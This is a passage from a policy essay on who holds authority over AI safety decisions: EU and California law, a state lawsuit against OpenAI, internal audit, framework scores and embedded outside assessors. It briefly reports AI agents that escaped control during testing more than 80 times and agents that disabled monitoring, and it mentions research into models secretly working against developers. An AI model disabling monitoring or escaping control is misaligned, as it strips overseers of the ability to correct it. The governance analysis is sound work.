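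Korbak also spoke with METR and Greenblatt. Neither is on the Act's list of people who can receive a protected report, even though OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate and had made him its technical contact.

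## Authority from outside: law, auditors and assessors

A court could demand answers from OpenAI that Tomek Korbak's colleagues could not. Even in disputes that never reach a court, outside authority gives a founder more to lose by overruling his own staff.

If a head of safety wants three more weeks of tests because she thinks they would be wise, a founder who refuses loses some of her goodwill. If the law requires the tests, he also risks a fine, a lawsuit and bad publicity, and company lawyers will want his reasons in writing. A contract with an outside assessor can have a similar effect if it lets the assessor say publicly that the company skipped the tests.

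Sarah Friar already has this kind of support, because OpenAI can't list its shares without its finance chief's signature. Neither European nor Californian law requires a head of safety to sign anything comparable before a company releases a model.

### The European code on who is responsible for risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

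Commitment 8 of that chapter requires a signatory to assign responsibility inside the company for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance, which means evidence that the company's controls are adequate. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the company must also document these assignments and report the results to its board or a similar body. The code lets the company decide how to structure the assurance work.

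Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing capacity to the people responsible. This requirement could help safety staff more than anything else in the commitment. When OpenAI's managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, Jan Leike could appeal only to a promise the company had made in a blog post. A team leader in the same position today could argue that the refusal breaches the code. But the code sets no amount, so her managers can answer that she already has enough.

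The AI Office can request documents from developers, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose these fines was due to begin in August 2026. OpenAI's forecasts to investors imply revenue of about $35 billion this year, so its maximum fine would be roughly $1 billion, enough for a founder to take seriously. But a breach would be hard to prove, because a company can comply with Commitment 8 by assigning a responsibility to someone the CEO can dismiss the next day.

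### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, uses outside assessors and makes sure its staff carry out the plan. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

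The words "comply with" matter most to safety staff, because they make a company's own promises legally binding. An evaluator who finds that colleagues skipped a test in the framework can now tell the CEO that the company is breaking the law, whereas in 2024 she could only have said that it had not kept a promise.

The fine is small, however. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 13 minutes of its revenue. A founder worried about this law would mostly fear the publicity and what investigators might find.

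The company also decides what to promise. OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Act, rather than the Preparedness Framework, which governs its releases. Nobody has yet asked a court whether the duty to comply also covers the release procedure in the older Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. If he is right, a Responsible Scaling Officer who objected to internal use of a model could cite company policy but not this part of the law. She might still have some legal support, because the Act also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic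 risk. Anthropic could therefore face legal trouble if it broke the stricter policy while telling the public that it follows it.

When a company's promises are enforceable, its lawyers have a reason to want it to promise less. A safety researcher drafting a framework wants exact thresholds and deadlines, while a lawyer sees each one as something the company could violate. The Act gives safety staff more influence once a demanding promise is in the framework, but it probably gives lawyers more influence while the company is still drafting it.

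### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate security or monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older than the Act. Bonta may have chosen them because the Act allows the attorney general to seek fines but doesn't mention court orders.

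Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. (The total would be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer.)

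A court order would matter much more. If a judge required OpenAI to monitor every test of an advanced model, Saachi Jain, its head of safety, could refuse to let an unmonitored test begin, and neither Altman nor Greg Brockman could waive the requirement to meet a launch date. The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant along with the company, so the directors responsible for the mission now have a legal reason of their own to ask management about testing.

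Lawsuits also change what people are willing to write down. An executive who dismisses a warning about monitoring, as some at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, must now expect state lawyers to read the reply. This gives safety researchers who put their warnings in writing some protection against a careless refusal, but managers may respond by discouraging written warnings. Bonta's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures about agents that disabled monitoring, so a lawyer could reasonably advise the company to publish less.

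OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Enforcement also depends on whether the state has people who understand the technology. Jenner & Block reported a year before the lawsuit that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". OpenAI's engineers will still know far more about its systems than the state does.

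### Three lines of responsibility for risk

A company can also set up an independent internal check. Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which Schuett (2023) describes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The teams that build and sell products are responsible for the risks they create. Other teams, such as compliance or security, support and challenge those teams. Internal auditors examine whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. They don't answer to senior management or run any of the work they examine.

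Under this model, OpenAI's researchers and product staff would be responsible for the risks, and Jain's teams and the Safety Advisory Group would challenge their handling of those risks. The model fits OpenAI badly because Jain reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence in 2025 that any developer had independent checks on its overall governance or on whether it followed its own safety framework. Most outside reviews covered narrower questions, such as whether a particular AI model could help with hacking.

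As a director of OpenAI, Helen Toner asked for the documents behind Altman's account of the GPT-4 approvals, which was an auditor's job. An internal auditor would routinely compare launches with approvals, so the directors would not have to suspect the CEO first, and he could not take the check as a personal accusation.

Schuett argues that auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, which weakens the evidence that auditing would make an AI company safer.

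He also accepts that auditing adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that its success depends on whether the individuals are good enough to recognise a bad practice. Capture is the most serious of these problems at a founder-led company. An auditor who owns shares and admires the founder may go easy on him even if she formally reports to the board. Anthropic could reduce this risk more easily than most because only independent directors sit on its audit committee, so an auditor could report to it on Dario Amodei without his sister present.

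Auditors also struggle to keep up with AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited once a year would release about three models between audits. They propose auditing different things at different speeds. Tests of a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, need scarce experts and can delay a launch. Checks on the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid for longer. Governance reviews cover who can approve a release, who can override a safeguard and whether warnings reach the board. They cost the least, cause the least delay and stay valid longest.

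Governance reviews are also the most useful for showing whether a founder has been ignoring safety staff. An auditor with no training in machine learning could count how often the CEO departed from the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and check whether the directors were told. But she couldn't judge the advice itself, so the directors may be reassured by complete paperwork about a model that the experts have misjudged.

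Companies also have to decide who employs the auditors. An outside firm is more independent, but giving it access to a model's code and weights creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists and gives them access to sensitive material in stages. This executive would have direct access to the board, which most heads of safety lack. But the power would belong to the audit executive, and safety staff would gain influence only when the executive confirmed what they had been saying.

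### How twelve frameworks scored on governance

The assessment by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit SaferAI, shows how far developers were from this model in December 2025. The researchers drew 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on every criterion and gave the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

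Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%, but a company that matched the best existing framework on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries but may have to invent new ways of analysing AI risks.

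Companies scored especially badly on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and many did not make clear who could make or veto the final decision.

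Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not how well the arrangements worked. Anthropic earned its 75% for a post whose holder has no published protection against dismissal, while OpenAI scored zero despite having a head of safety with staff and duties. A company could probably raise its score by adding a page to its framework without giving anyone the power to refuse a launch. The scores are better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to, and California's law requires companies to do what their frameworks promise.

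### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors can examine what a company does as well as what it writes. In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving evaluators employee-like access so that they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Altman endorsed the proposal, and Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements that autumn.

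Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-level access to a team from METR. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cited a Reuters report from that week, which said that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in talks over the terms.

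OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in a post titled "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct models during training.

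| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Models, data and records that OpenAI agrees for each assessment; no access to internal Slack messages |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, but can ask for others |
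| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information; METR can dispute this publicly | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Ending | No termination terms made public | Apollo's work lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks; no termination terms made public |

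METR has much broader access at Anthropic, but the company can still redact much of what METR reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR itself was unsure how to interpret some of it.

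The report still raised concern among researchers about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A worried Anthropic employee can now cite an outside assessment when she argues with her managers.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle level, whose evaluators would receive more information and could publish without permission.

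Critics said that OpenAI's arrangements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Access to employees matters because they often know which tests the company skipped. Boise State Public Radio also reported OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

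Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams. The article also describes the earlier outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. Apollo has four months, which should allow it to work more carefully.

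As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, although Amodei's proposal included such a check. Transluce may come closest. It and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That could give outsiders their first independent view of whether Altman or his delegate listens to the safety staff.

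Goodfire's work is the most likely to help those staff directly. If its tools show that a training run has gone wrong, OpenAI's researchers can use the evidence the same day when arguing about whether to continue. But Goodfire will serve OpenAI more than oversee it.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because their authority comes from the law, whereas METR's comes from Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written before the October terms came out, argued that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. The essay also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

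The criticism is fair about formal power. Ending the arrangement would still hurt Anthropic, since it announced METR's access publicly and investors would ask what it wanted to hide. OpenAI could drop its assessors with less embarrassment by letting a short contract expire.

Assessors could also make a founder less willing to listen to his own staff. An executive who wants to launch can cite a reassuring report from METR against an employee who disagrees, even if METR never examined the problem that worries her. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them. Its members have an interest in keeping control of those processes, but internal teams do usually know their systems better than outside assessors do.

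### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented its assessors as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. The accord's separate internal teams and board committee resemble the three lines model, with outside auditors or evaluators as a further check.

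On 3 December the White House announced that all six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they know which standards to apply. Companies will probably turn to firms they already work with, because four weeks is a short time to find a good auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI could name the assessors they announced in the autumn.

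The Accord sets no fine for missing a deadline, but a company that publicly promised an audit and then didn't hire an auditor might face a claim that it had misled the public, similar to the one Bonta has made against OpenAI. It would also have broken a promise to a president who has other ways to cause it trouble. These risks give a company's lawyers and government relations staff a strong reason to make sure an auditor is in place by the deadline, but less reason to care how good the audit is.

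The deadline could have a larger effect at Meta and SpaceX, whose 2025 frameworks didn't name anyone responsible for approving a release. Each company must now be able to show the White House that it has a safety team, and an outside auditor will need a contact there. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk could satisfy the announced terms by giving existing employees new titles. The January standards would be more effective if they required the head of the safety team to meet the directors without the founder present and barred anyone from dismissing that person without the directors' consent.
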